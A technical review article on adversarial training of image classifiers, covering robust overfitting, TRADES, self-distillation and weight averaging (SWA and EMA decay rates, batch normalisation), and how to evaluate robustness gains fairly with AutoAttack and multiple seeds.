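# Weight averaging and self-distillation in adversarially robust training

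## Adversarial training and the late decline in robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Adversarial training is the main defence. Before each update of the network's weights, an attack alters the training images, within a fixed limit, to make the network's loss as large as possible. The update then lowers the loss on those altered images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) still describes adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence, meaning the best of those tested by attacks rather than proven mathematically.

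In adversarial training, a network often reaches its best accuracy under attack partway through, then loses several points over the remaining epochs (passes through the training data). Two remedies, weight averaging and self-distillation, smooth the training. Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights in place of the latest weights. Self-distillation trains the network on the graded predictions of another copy of itself instead of all-or-nothing labels.

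### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped round a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network, θ its weights, and δ the change the attacker makes. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. E is the average over the data. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no entry of δ may be larger than ε in absolute value. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

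Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a usual limit of ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8. Some papers write the same limit as 8, on the raw scale, or as 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the limit, computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips back any value that has left the limit. Then it repeats:

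x′ ← Π [ x′ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x′; θ), y ) ) ]

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the image x′, and Π is the clipping. A common setting, PGD-10, uses ten steps of 2/255. Without clipping, ten steps in one direction would move a pixel value 20/255 from its start, beyond the allowed limit. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. A single-step attack needs much less computation, but training with it can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

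Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This does not rule out a better perturbation that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

A trained network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack. It is also only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may lower it further, so papers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack,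 a fixed set of four strong attacks.

### TRADES

Robustness costs clean accuracy: the same architecture reached 95.2% when Mądry and colleagues trained it on clean images alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that exchange explicit. They split the robust error into the images that the network already gets wrong and those that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where an attack can push them across. In the network above, about 13 test images in 100 are wrong from the start and PGD with twenty steps takes another 41 or 42. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each part:

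min over θ of E [ L( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

The first term is the clean loss. The second penalises the difference between the network's predictions on x and on x′, the nearby point where PGD finds the largest difference. Only the first term uses the true label; the second uses the network's own prediction on the clean image instead.

The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, against 47.0% for the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of this lead of nearly ten points turned out to depend on when training stopped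 rather than on the better loss.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the Mądry experiment on CIFAR-10 and followed the network through 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The early epochs looked normal. Shortly after the first drop, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% under PGD-10. Then it began to fall, while robust accuracy on the training images went on climbing. Over the last five epochs it averaged 48.6%. (Rice and colleagues print these figures as errors, 43.2% and 51.4%.)

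This gradual fall is called robust overfitting, and the 8.2-point drop from the peak to the end is called the best-to-last gap. Clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Experience with ordinary training would not have led them to expect the decline either, because there the test loss usually keeps improving and practitioners train for as long as they can.

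The same pattern appeared in the other data sets that Rice and colleagues tried, and under TRADES:

| Data and training loss | Limit | Peak robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Clean accuracy, at the peak and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1%, 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 | 84.1%, 85.0% |
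| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7%, 54.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers), PGD training | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8%, 90.0% |
| ImageNet, PGD training | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0%, 49.5% |

The ImageNet row deserves less weight than the others because it comes from further training of networks that another group had released, and the final robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine points.

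Gentler learning-rate schedules do not remove the decline. Rice and colleagues tried linear, cosine and many-step schedules, and robust accuracy changed more smoothly but still fell, from a lower peak. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) used a different schedule and saw the decline begin shortly after the first learning-rate reduction, at epoch 60 of 150. They also found that robust test loss worsened more than accuracy, rising to around 4, whereas a network that assigned equal probability to each of the ten classes would have a loss of only 2.3. Most of the excess came from test images that the network misclassified, on which its loss was extremely high.

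### Early stopping and what it leaves unsolved

Rice and colleagues proposed early stopping, which means saving the network regularly during training and keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on images held out from training. With 1,000 held-out images and a ResNet-18, they reached a robust test accuracy of 53.1%. Choosing the checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set itself would have given 53.3%, only 0.2 percentage points more.

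Early stopping also erased the lead of TRADES. Plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, matched the 56.6% robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The public TRADES code itself stops at epoch 76, one epoch after its learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran the same schedule to epoch 100, the checkpoint just after the drop was still the best. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes from later benchmarks that early stopping alone matches the gains from almost all the improvements proposed up to then. A remedy for robust overfitting therefore has to beat the early-stopped network, because the final one is easy to beat.

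Early stopping leaves room for improvement. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is usually not the one with the best clean accuracy, so stopping at peak robust accuracy gives up clean accuracy that further training would have added (half a point on CIFAR-10 in the table above and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100). The peak is also brief, and a run with widely spaced checkpoints can miss it. Because it comes just after the learning rate drops, the chosen network has had very little training at the low rate. Early stopping also cannot return a network better than the best one the run passed through.

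### Soft labels, temperature and distillation

The labels in an ordinary data set are hard: each puts all the probability on one class. A soft label spreads it. Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a cat. The network computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

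T is the temperature, normally 1. If the logits for this photograph are 5, 3 and −1, the possible labels are:

| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities of the wrong classes carry useful information. At T = 1 this network assigns dog about 55 times the probability of truck, which reflects that the animal in the photograph looks somewhat like a dog, and the hard label omits this. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) interprets the idea geometrically: if several classes receive high probability, the image probably lies near the boundary between them. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, which makes their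 predictions almost as uninformative as hard labels. A higher temperature corrects for this without changing the order of the classes.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the soft labels of another, the teacher. Hinton and colleagues used a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. The first compares the student with the teacher, both at temperature T, and the second compares the student at temperature 1 with the true label. They multiplied the first by T² because its gradients scale as 1/T², so changing the temperature would otherwise change the relative influence of the two terms. They generally got the best results with much less weight on the second term.

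*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows that at T = 1 the sum equals a single cross-entropy against a blend of the true label and the teacher's prediction. With equal weights, the target for the photograph is about 94% cat, 6% dog and 0.1% truck. Label smoothing, an older technique that spreads a little probability evenly over all classes, is therefore distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every image.

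For cross-entropy at T = 1, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target's. Suppose the student gives the photograph 95% cat, 4% dog and 1% truck. Training on the hard label keeps pushing the cat logit up, because softmax never quite reaches 100%. With the soft label at T = 1, training pushes the cat logit down and the dog logit up, and the gradient vanishes once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

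In an early test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large, heavily regularised network that made 67 test errors and a smaller network without regularisation that made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the soft labels of the large one, its teacher, at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

Distillation alone does not involve an attack, and Rice and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger attacks defeated. The methods discussed here use distillation within adversarial training. The student still trains on attacked images, as Lee and Chung describe, but its target is the soft label of a robust teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or averaged version of the student, with the same architecture.

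### Smoothing the weights and smoothing the targets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with self-distillation and obtained a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than with early stopping. Across five data sets, they reported gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. The combined results do not show whether the gains came from averaging the model's weights or from changing its training targets through self-distillation.

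Weight averaging acts on the weights θ. In its basic form it leaves the attack, the loss and the labels unchanged, and the optimiser updates the raw weights as usual. The program also keeps a second, averaged set of weights, which the user tests and deploys. Distillation acts on the labels y and changes the loss, so the optimiser updates the raw weights differently. It also needs a teacher, which someone must train beforehand or build during the run. The averaged weights can serve as this teacher, which combines the two remedies in one method.

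## How to keep a running average of the weights

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging an optimiser's successive weights to David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues revived it for neural networks in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), calling it stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They trained without adversarial attacks and gained about half a percentage point of test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

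Three groups applied the method to adversarial training within weeks of one another in autumn 2020. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, first released that September, presented averaging as a substitute for training several networks that needs less computation. Chen and colleagues published their method combining SWA and self-distillation on 28 September. In October, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, reported a gain from averaging alone and wrote that they knew of no earlier study of its effect on robustness. Averaging has since become routine. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare more than twenty fast training methods and include averaging in the default configuration.

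### The procedure

Let θ be the raw weights and θ′ the averaged weights. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run PGD on the current batch of images, using the raw weights to compute the gradients.
2. Update the raw weights on the attacked images, exactly as in plain adversarial training.
3. Move the averaged weights a little towards the new raw weights.

Testing takes two more:

4. Give the averaged network batch normalisation statistics that fit its own weights.
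5. Attack the averaged network itself and count the images it still classifies correctly.

An attack computed on the raw network and reused on the averaged one would be weaker than an attack computed on the averaged network itself, so the measured robust accuracy would be too high.

In this basic form, the averaged weights θ′ do not affect the training of the raw weights θ. With the same random seed, the raw weights are the same at every step with or without averaging, so a single run yields both the raw and the averaged network for comparison.

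Averaging adds little time or memory. Izmailov and colleagues put the additional training memory at around 10%, because a network's activations take up far more memory than its weights. Pan and Yao measured PGD training at 7,027 seconds with averaging and 6,954 without, with peak memory of 1.39 GB and 1.30 GB respectively. Testing requires running only one network.

Users can easily test the wrong weights by accident. In the public code of Chen and colleagues, a flag turns on averaging during training, and the user has to pass the same flag at test time to evaluate the averaged network.

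### Equal and exponential averages

SWA gives every snapshot of the weights the same influence. If θ′ is already the mean of n snapshots, the update is

θ′ ← ( n·θ′ + θ ) / ( n + 1 )

The program needs only the running mean and the count, so it can discard the old snapshots. An exponential moving average (EMA) uses a fixed decay rate τ, slightly below 1:

θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

SWA is an EMA whose decay rate changes. Let t = n + 1 be the number of snapshots including the new one. The SWA update then becomes

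θ′ ← ( (t − 1) / t )·θ′ + ( 1 / t )·θ

which is the EMA formula with τ = (t − 1)/t. The rate is 0 for the first snapshot, 0.5 for the second and 0.99 for the hundredth. Each new snapshot therefore moves an SWA average less than the one before, whereas in an EMA the newest snapshot always enters with the same share, 1 − τ, and every later update shrinks that share by a factor of τ.

This matters under robust overfitting. An SWA average gives the good snapshots from around the peak the same weight as every overfitted snapshot that follows, while an EMA gradually loses the good ones. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that overfitting increasingly affected the averaged weights after the learning rate dropped. Early stopping is therefore still necessary, and it should be based on the averaged network's accuracy.

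A third variant, Latest Weight Averaging, equally averages the last few checkpoints in a rolling window. It has to store all of them so it can remove the oldest.

### The decay rate as a length of memory

Decay rates look alike, so it helps to convert them into a number of steps. In an EMA with decay rate τ, a snapshot that is k steps old has a share of (1 − τ)·τᵏ, and the average age of the snapshots is about 1/(1 − τ) steps, which is 2,000 steps for τ = 0.9995 and 1,000 for τ = 0.999. Snapshots younger than the average age make up 63% of the EMA, and those younger than three times that age make up 95%.

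A step covers one batch. For batch size B and N training images, the memory in epochs is

B / ( N·(1 − τ) )

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so Pan and Yao's setting gives 128 / (50,000 × 0.0005), or about 5 epochs. The table compares this setting with two other published ones. Its last column shows the share of the average that still comes from the initial weights, which is τ raised to the number of training steps.

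| Setting | τ | Batch size | Memory in steps | Memory in epochs | Starting weights left after 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yao | 0.9995 | 128 | 2,000 | 5.1 | 82%, 38%, 14%, 2% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.999 | 512 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 91%, 61%, 38%, 14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | √0.995 ≈ 0.9975 | 512 | 400 | 4.1 | 78%, 29%, 9%, 1% |

Rebuffi and colleagues use a τ further from 1 than Pan and Yao do, but average over twice as much data. The τ closest to 1 therefore does not give the longest average, measured in epochs.

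A longer memory cancels more of the step-to-step fluctuation, but it also makes the average lag further behind the raw weights. If the raw weights drift steadily in one direction, the average is roughly where they were one memory length earlier. The length of the run therefore matters too. The memory covers less than 3% of Rebuffi and colleagues' 400-epoch run and 5% of Pan and Yao's 100-epoch run.

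### Changing the batch size

Gowal and colleagues state their decay rate as 0.995 per 1,024 images. With a batch size of 512, it takes two updates to cover that many images, so each update needs a decay rate of √0.995.

Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, turned this into a general rule: when the batch size grows by a factor κ, raise τ to the power κ. The derivation is short. Suppose the raw weights hardly move during κ small-batch steps. Each update multiplies the old average by τ and fills the remainder with nearly the same θ, so after κ updates the average is

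τ^κ·θ′ + (1 − τ^κ)·θ

One step with the large batch has to produce the same result, so its decay rate must be τ^κ. Busbridge and colleagues also proved the rule under weaker assumptions, in the limit of small learning rates.

Pan and Yao's τ = 0.9995 for a batch of 128 thus becomes 0.9995⁴, or about 0.998, for a batch of 512. Leaving τ at 0.9995 would keep the memory at 2,000 steps, but those steps would cover 20 epochs instead of 5. Using Rebuffi and colleagues' τ = 0.999 with a batch of 128 cuts the memory from 10 epochs to 2.6. Keeping it at 10 epochs requires a τ of about 0.99975.

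Busbridge and colleagues tested the rule in ordinary training. They tuned a ResNet on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024, with τ = 0.9999, and then trained it at batch sizes from 512 to 4,096. The averaged network's accuracy stayed close to the original when they applied the rule, but dropped significantly when they left τ unchanged. In a speech recognition experiment, the final accuracy was similar either way, because training was so long compared with the average's memory. A wrong τ does much more damage when the averaged network also acts as the teacher. In one such experiment, at a batch size of 32,768, accuracy fell by 44.6 points without the rule and by 1.6 points with it.

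None of these experiments used adversarial training, but the rule should still apply to it, because the only assumption the derivation makes about the loss is that its gradients change slowly from step to step.

### When to start and how often to update

An EMA started at the first training step begins with random weights. In Pan and Yao's setting, these still make up 82% of the average after one epoch and 14% after ten. Accuracy measured on the averaged network this early reflects the leftover random weights as much as the training.

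Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, deal with this by warming up the decay rate. At step t they use

min( τ, t / (t + c) )

where c is a constant. With c = 1, this is the SWA rate until it reaches τ, and the share of the random weights after t steps is 1/(t + 1). After one epoch at a batch size of 128, that is about a quarter of one per cent instead of 82%.

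With a larger c, old weights fade from the average faster. During the warm-up, the memory is 1 + t/c steps, so with c = 10 the average covers roughly the latest tenth of the training so far. Wang and Wang tried values up to 10,000 and found that large ones weakened robustness. The formula suggests this is because the memory becomes too short to average much. With c = 10,000, it would still be less than six steps at the end of their 120 epochs.

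The starting point matters more for SWA, because a poor early snapshot counts as much as later ones in the final average. Izmailov and colleagues train conventionally for about 75% of the planned epochs, then begin averaging. Hwang and colleagues begin at epoch 100 of 200 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, close to when robustness peaks in Rice and colleagues' runs. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the onset of overfitting varied too much to choose a fixed later start, so Hwang and colleagues averaged from the first epoch.

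Izmailov and colleagues add one snapshot per epoch, whereas Gowal and colleagues update the average at every step. Wang and Wang compared the two frequencies. At their best, the networks performed nearly the same, but updating at every step gave slightly higher clean accuracy and a slower decline afterwards. Since the extra computation is negligible, updating at every step is the sensible default. Anyone who updates once per epoch must rescale τ, again by the rule of Busbridge and colleagues. With 391 steps per epoch, 0.9995 per step becomes 0.9995³⁹¹, or 0.82, per epoch. Leaving τ at 0.9995 would give a memory of 2,000 epochs, so the average would barely move during the run.

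### Which network to attack

Adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, uses images that depend on the network, so the program could create them by attacking either the current weights or their running average.

Hwang and colleagues approached this through ensembles, groups of networks that combine their predictions, and described what they call a dilemma of decoupling. Training on attacks against each member separately makes the members robust, but the ensemble is never trained on attacks designed against it as a whole. Training on attacks against the whole ensemble leaves the members weak, because the attacked images are less harmful to each one. It also makes the members more alike, because they all learn from the same images, and combining similar networks brings little benefit.

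Averaging largely avoids the problem. The attack targets the raw weights, which the next update will change, so the training images are as harmful to the raw network as PGD can make them. The averaged weights are close to the raw ones, so an attack on the raw network is nearly as strong against the averaged network.

Hwang and colleagues update the average after every step and, at the end of each epoch, copy it back into the network being trained. This changes the basic procedure and carries its own risks. They describe the average as an equal mean over the last four epochs, or 4 × 391 = 1,564 steps. Their printed algorithm differs slightly, because it multiplies the old average by (w − 1)/w, where w counts the steps up to 1,564 and then stays there. The result is SWA for the first four epochs and afterwards an EMA with τ = 1563/1564, or 0.99936. The rate of Gowal and colleagues, converted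 to the same batch size of 128, is 0.99937, so the two EMAs discount old weights at practically the same rate.

After each epoch, the method also finds the training images that the averaged network misclassifies under attack and makes them three times as likely to appear in the next epoch. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the best checkpoint of plain PGD training had a robust accuracy of 53.0% under PGD-10. The averaging method reached 56.1% without this resampling and 58.6% with it, so resampling contributed nearly half of the total gain. The averaged runs also used a higher learning rate, so the 3.1-point gain without resampling is not purely the effect of averaging.

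Results on SVHN show that a single good checkpoint can be misleading. The best plain checkpoint scored 67.4% under PGD-10, compared with 63.0% for the weight-averaged network. But the plain checkpoints around it had a mean score of 57.4%, and under PGD-20 the best checkpoint fell to 58.5%, below the averaged network's 61.5%.

Wang and Wang call their method self-ensemble adversarial training (SEAT). It also attacks the raw weights, but it never copies the average back or resamples the images. It keeps an EMA from the first step, with the warm-up described above, and lowers the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden drops. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SEAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.3%, compared with 44.4% for plain PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 84.3%. SEAT also did better than a real ensemble of five TRADES networks trained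 with different values of β, whose averaged predictions reached 49.2% under AutoAttack and required five times the training. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-100, where SEAT gained 4.0 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.8 points of clean accuracy.

### The learning-rate schedule

Most of SEAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 depends on the learning-rate schedule. Wang and Wang repeated the experiment with five schedules, and these are the accuracies of the averaged networks:

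| Schedule | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase (sudden drops) | 80.9% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| Warm-up of the learning rate | 82.7% | 55.3% | 45.8% |
| Cosine | 83.0% | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| Piecewise linear (the SEAT default) | 83.7% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Cyclic | 83.1% | 56.0% | 51.4% |

With the staircase schedule, averaging beats plain PGD training by only 1.5 points under AutoAttack. Wang and Wang suggest that successive networks become almost identical after each drop, leaving nothing to combine. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The table covers only averaged networks, so it does not show how much a gentler schedule would have improved the raw weights.

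The five schedules differ by 1.5 points under PGD and by 5.6 under AutoAttack. Wang and Wang suspect that networks trained on PGD attacks are particularly good at resisting PGD. This is a reason for caution about the figures of Hwang and colleagues, who did not report AutoAttack results. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when they ran PGD for 1,000 steps, but a longer PGD attack does not show how well the networks resist other kinds of attack.

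The original argument for SWA also involved the learning rate. At a high constant rate, the raw weights keep circling a region of good solutions, and their mean lies nearer its centre. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant rate of 0.05. The individual snapshots were about 65% accurate, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards gave 81.7%. The same architecture reached 80.8% with conventional training, in which the rate decays. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* accordingly suggests that averaging may act as a proxy for lowering the learning rate.

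If the learning rate has already fallen, the weights move less, so there is less to average out. Izmailov and colleagues found that in ordinary training an EMA combined with a decaying rate performed about as well as no averaging. For SWA they recommend either a constant rate between the highest and lowest values of the conventional schedule, or a cyclical rate that falls during each cycle and then jumps back up, with a snapshot taken at each low point. Hwang and colleagues chose a constant rate and multiplied the usual rate by the length of their window in epochs, so that training resumed at 0.04. They found cyclical rates worse than constant ones, but in Wang and Wang's table the cyclic schedule is level with the best.

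A gradual learning-rate schedule is safer, but averaging can also work with a staircase schedule. Gowal et al. gained 1.4 points from averaging with a staircase, measured with a mixture of strong attacks that included parts of AutoAttack. Adding TRADES lowered SEAT's result from 51.3% to 49.9%, which Wang and Wang attribute to TRADES working poorly with any schedule except a staircase. Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. both combine TRADES with averaging in their strongest recipes, and both use a staircase when they train without extra data.

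For a while after a sudden drop in the learning rate, the average mixes very different weights from before and after the drop. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the accuracy of the averaged network dip at that point before it recovered. With a memory of ten epochs, the old weights still make up more than a third of the average ten epochs after the drop, so a comparison of raw and averaged weights during that period is biased against the average.

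### Batch normalisation

Most of these networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each channel of activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A layer takes the mean and variance from the current batch during training, but at test time it uses stored estimates built up over many batches. The optimiser does not update these estimates, so a program that averages only the trainable weights will leave them out.

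The raw network's estimates do not fit the averaged network, whose different weights produce different activations. After training, Izmailov and colleagues pass the training images once through the averaged network in training mode, so the layers collect new estimates while the weights stay fixed. Testing the averaged network at many checkpoints requires a separate pass for each.

Averaging the stored estimates along with the weights takes less compute than recomputing them, but it is only approximately right. Suppose a channel outputs w·x, where x has a variance of 1, and two snapshots have w = 0.9 and w = 1.1. The output variances are 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01, but the averaged weight is 1, which gives an output variance of 1. The error of 0.01 equals the variance of w between the snapshots. It is negligible while the snapshots are close together but grows as they move apart, as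 in the first epochs or just after a drop in the learning rate. Recomputing is therefore the better choice for any result that matters.

The stored estimates are exponential averages with their own decay rate. Busbridge and colleagues found that this rate should also change with the batch size, though the effect is smaller than for the weights.

Adversarial training also requires a choice between clean and attacked images for the extra pass. Hwang and colleagues had to make this choice because they copy the average back into the training network every epoch and their attack relies on the stored estimates. Attacked images would match what the network trains on, but producing them would have required another round of PGD every epoch. Clean images gave similar final robustness. This surprised them, because they expected attacked images to produce quite different activations, and they did not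 explain it.

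## How to measure what averaging adds

Published gains in robust accuracy from averaging on CIFAR-10 range from about 1 to about 7 points. Much of that spread comes from the choice of baseline, learning-rate schedule and checkpoint, so a reader needs to know how the comparison was made before using the number.

### One run, two networks

The cleanest comparison uses the raw and averaged networks from the same run, because a difference between two separate runs also reflects their random seeds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, did this by saving the raw weights and their EMA together every 100 batches. The averaged networks did no better than chance with outdated batch normalisation statistics, so Pan had to recalibrate those statistics on 4,096 training images before comparing the networks.

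The averaged and raw networks each need their own checkpoint, chosen by that network's robust accuracy on held-out images. The averaged weights lag behind the raw weights, so the two networks can peak at different epochs, and testing both at one network's best epoch puts the other at a disadvantage. Choosing checkpoints by test-set accuracy inflates the reported accuracy, because it favors epochs that scored well by chance. The raw network's accuracy varies more between epochs, so its result tends to be inflated more, which makes the gain from averaging look smaller than it is.

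On a held-out validation set of 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. Because of this noise, the validation accuracy of the checkpoint that scores highest is too high on average, so only its test accuracy belongs in the comparison.

A weak attack can also select the wrong checkpoint, so a good validation score does not replace a final test with a strong attack. One of Pan's networks, trained with a single-step attack, scored 43.2% on the validation images under PGD-10 but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Another scored 59.2% on the validation images under PGD-10 but only 25.6% on the test images under PGD with 50 steps. Pan attributes this gap to the network having memorised the validation distribution, which would be surprising if the 1,000 validation images really played no part in training.

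### Best and last checkpoints

A fair report gives results for both the best and the last checkpoint, because the two can lead to different conclusions. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a training method called BETA-AT performed about as well as its competitors at the best checkpoint but much better at the last, because it did not suffer from robust overfitting. Reporting only the last checkpoint would have made its stability look like greater robustness, while reporting only the best would have hidden that stability.

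For averaging, simple arithmetic separates the two benefits:

gain at the end = (averaged peak − raw peak) + (raw best-to-last gap − averaged best-to-last gap)

Suppose one run produces these robust accuracies:

| | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Best-to-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 52.0% | 45.0% | 7.0 |
| Averaged weights | 53.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Difference (points) | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

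Averaging adds 6.0 points at the end of training, 1.5 from a higher peak and 4.5 from a smaller decline afterward. Someone who already stops early gains only the 1.5. Comparing the best averaged checkpoint with the last raw one would give a gain of 8.5 points, because it counts the entire raw decline as a benefit of averaging. Comparing the last averaged checkpoint with the best raw one would make averaging appear to lower the score by a point.

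*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. This is easy to confuse with the best-to-last gap, but a network can have a large generalisation gap at its peak and lose no robust test accuracy afterwards.

### The final attack

PGD is good enough for following a run, but the final figure should come from AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it:

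- APGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD on the difference of logits ratio uses the same search with a loss that does not change when the network scales all its logits up or down.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

Using a variety of attacks guards against gradient masking, in which a network resists an attack only because its gradients are uninformative. Gowal and colleagues trained one large network with MART, a loss that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images, and measured 71.1% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps. Accuracy fell to 60.6% under their stronger mixture of attacks. The PGD figure was therefore too high by about ten points, which is more than any plausible gain from averaging.

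The full suite takes a lot of computation, and the two APGD attacks alone often give nearly the same result. On Pan's successful networks, adding FAB and Square changed the result by at most 0.02 points. It is therefore reasonable to run only the two APGD attacks while choosing settings.

### How many seeds

When Gowal and colleagues trained the same baseline ten times on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for robust accuracy and 1.20 points for clean accuracy. A single pair of runs can therefore reveal a one-point change in robust accuracy but provides very little evidence about a one-point change in clean accuracy.

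The choice of test images also adds error. If two networks disagree on a tenth of 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.3 points. Using more seeds does not remove this error if every network is tested on the same images.

Detecting rare collapses takes many more runs. Pan saw no catastrophic overfitting in four runs of a new method on CIFAR-10, but calculated that this is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. A mean can also hide a collapse. In the FastAT Benchmark, ELLE averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so the mean does not represent a typical run.

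### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao released this benchmark in April 2026 to compare fast training methods on equal terms. Public leaderboards mix networks of different sizes, training lengths and amounts of extra data, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better training method. Pan and Yao reimplemented every method in one codebase and allowed no extra data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

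Each run lasts 100 epochs and uses a one-cycle schedule, in which the learning rate rises gradually to a peak of 0.1 and then falls almost to zero. Pan and Yao hold out 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), keep the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on them, and report the mean test result over three seeds. Two of the entries are PGD training without and with averaging:

| Data | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with | Robust gain (points) |
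|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 82.36% | 44.33% | 50.49% | 6.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 57.62% | 21.44% | 26.90% | 5.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37% | 48.07% | 17.04% | 19.77% | 2.73 |

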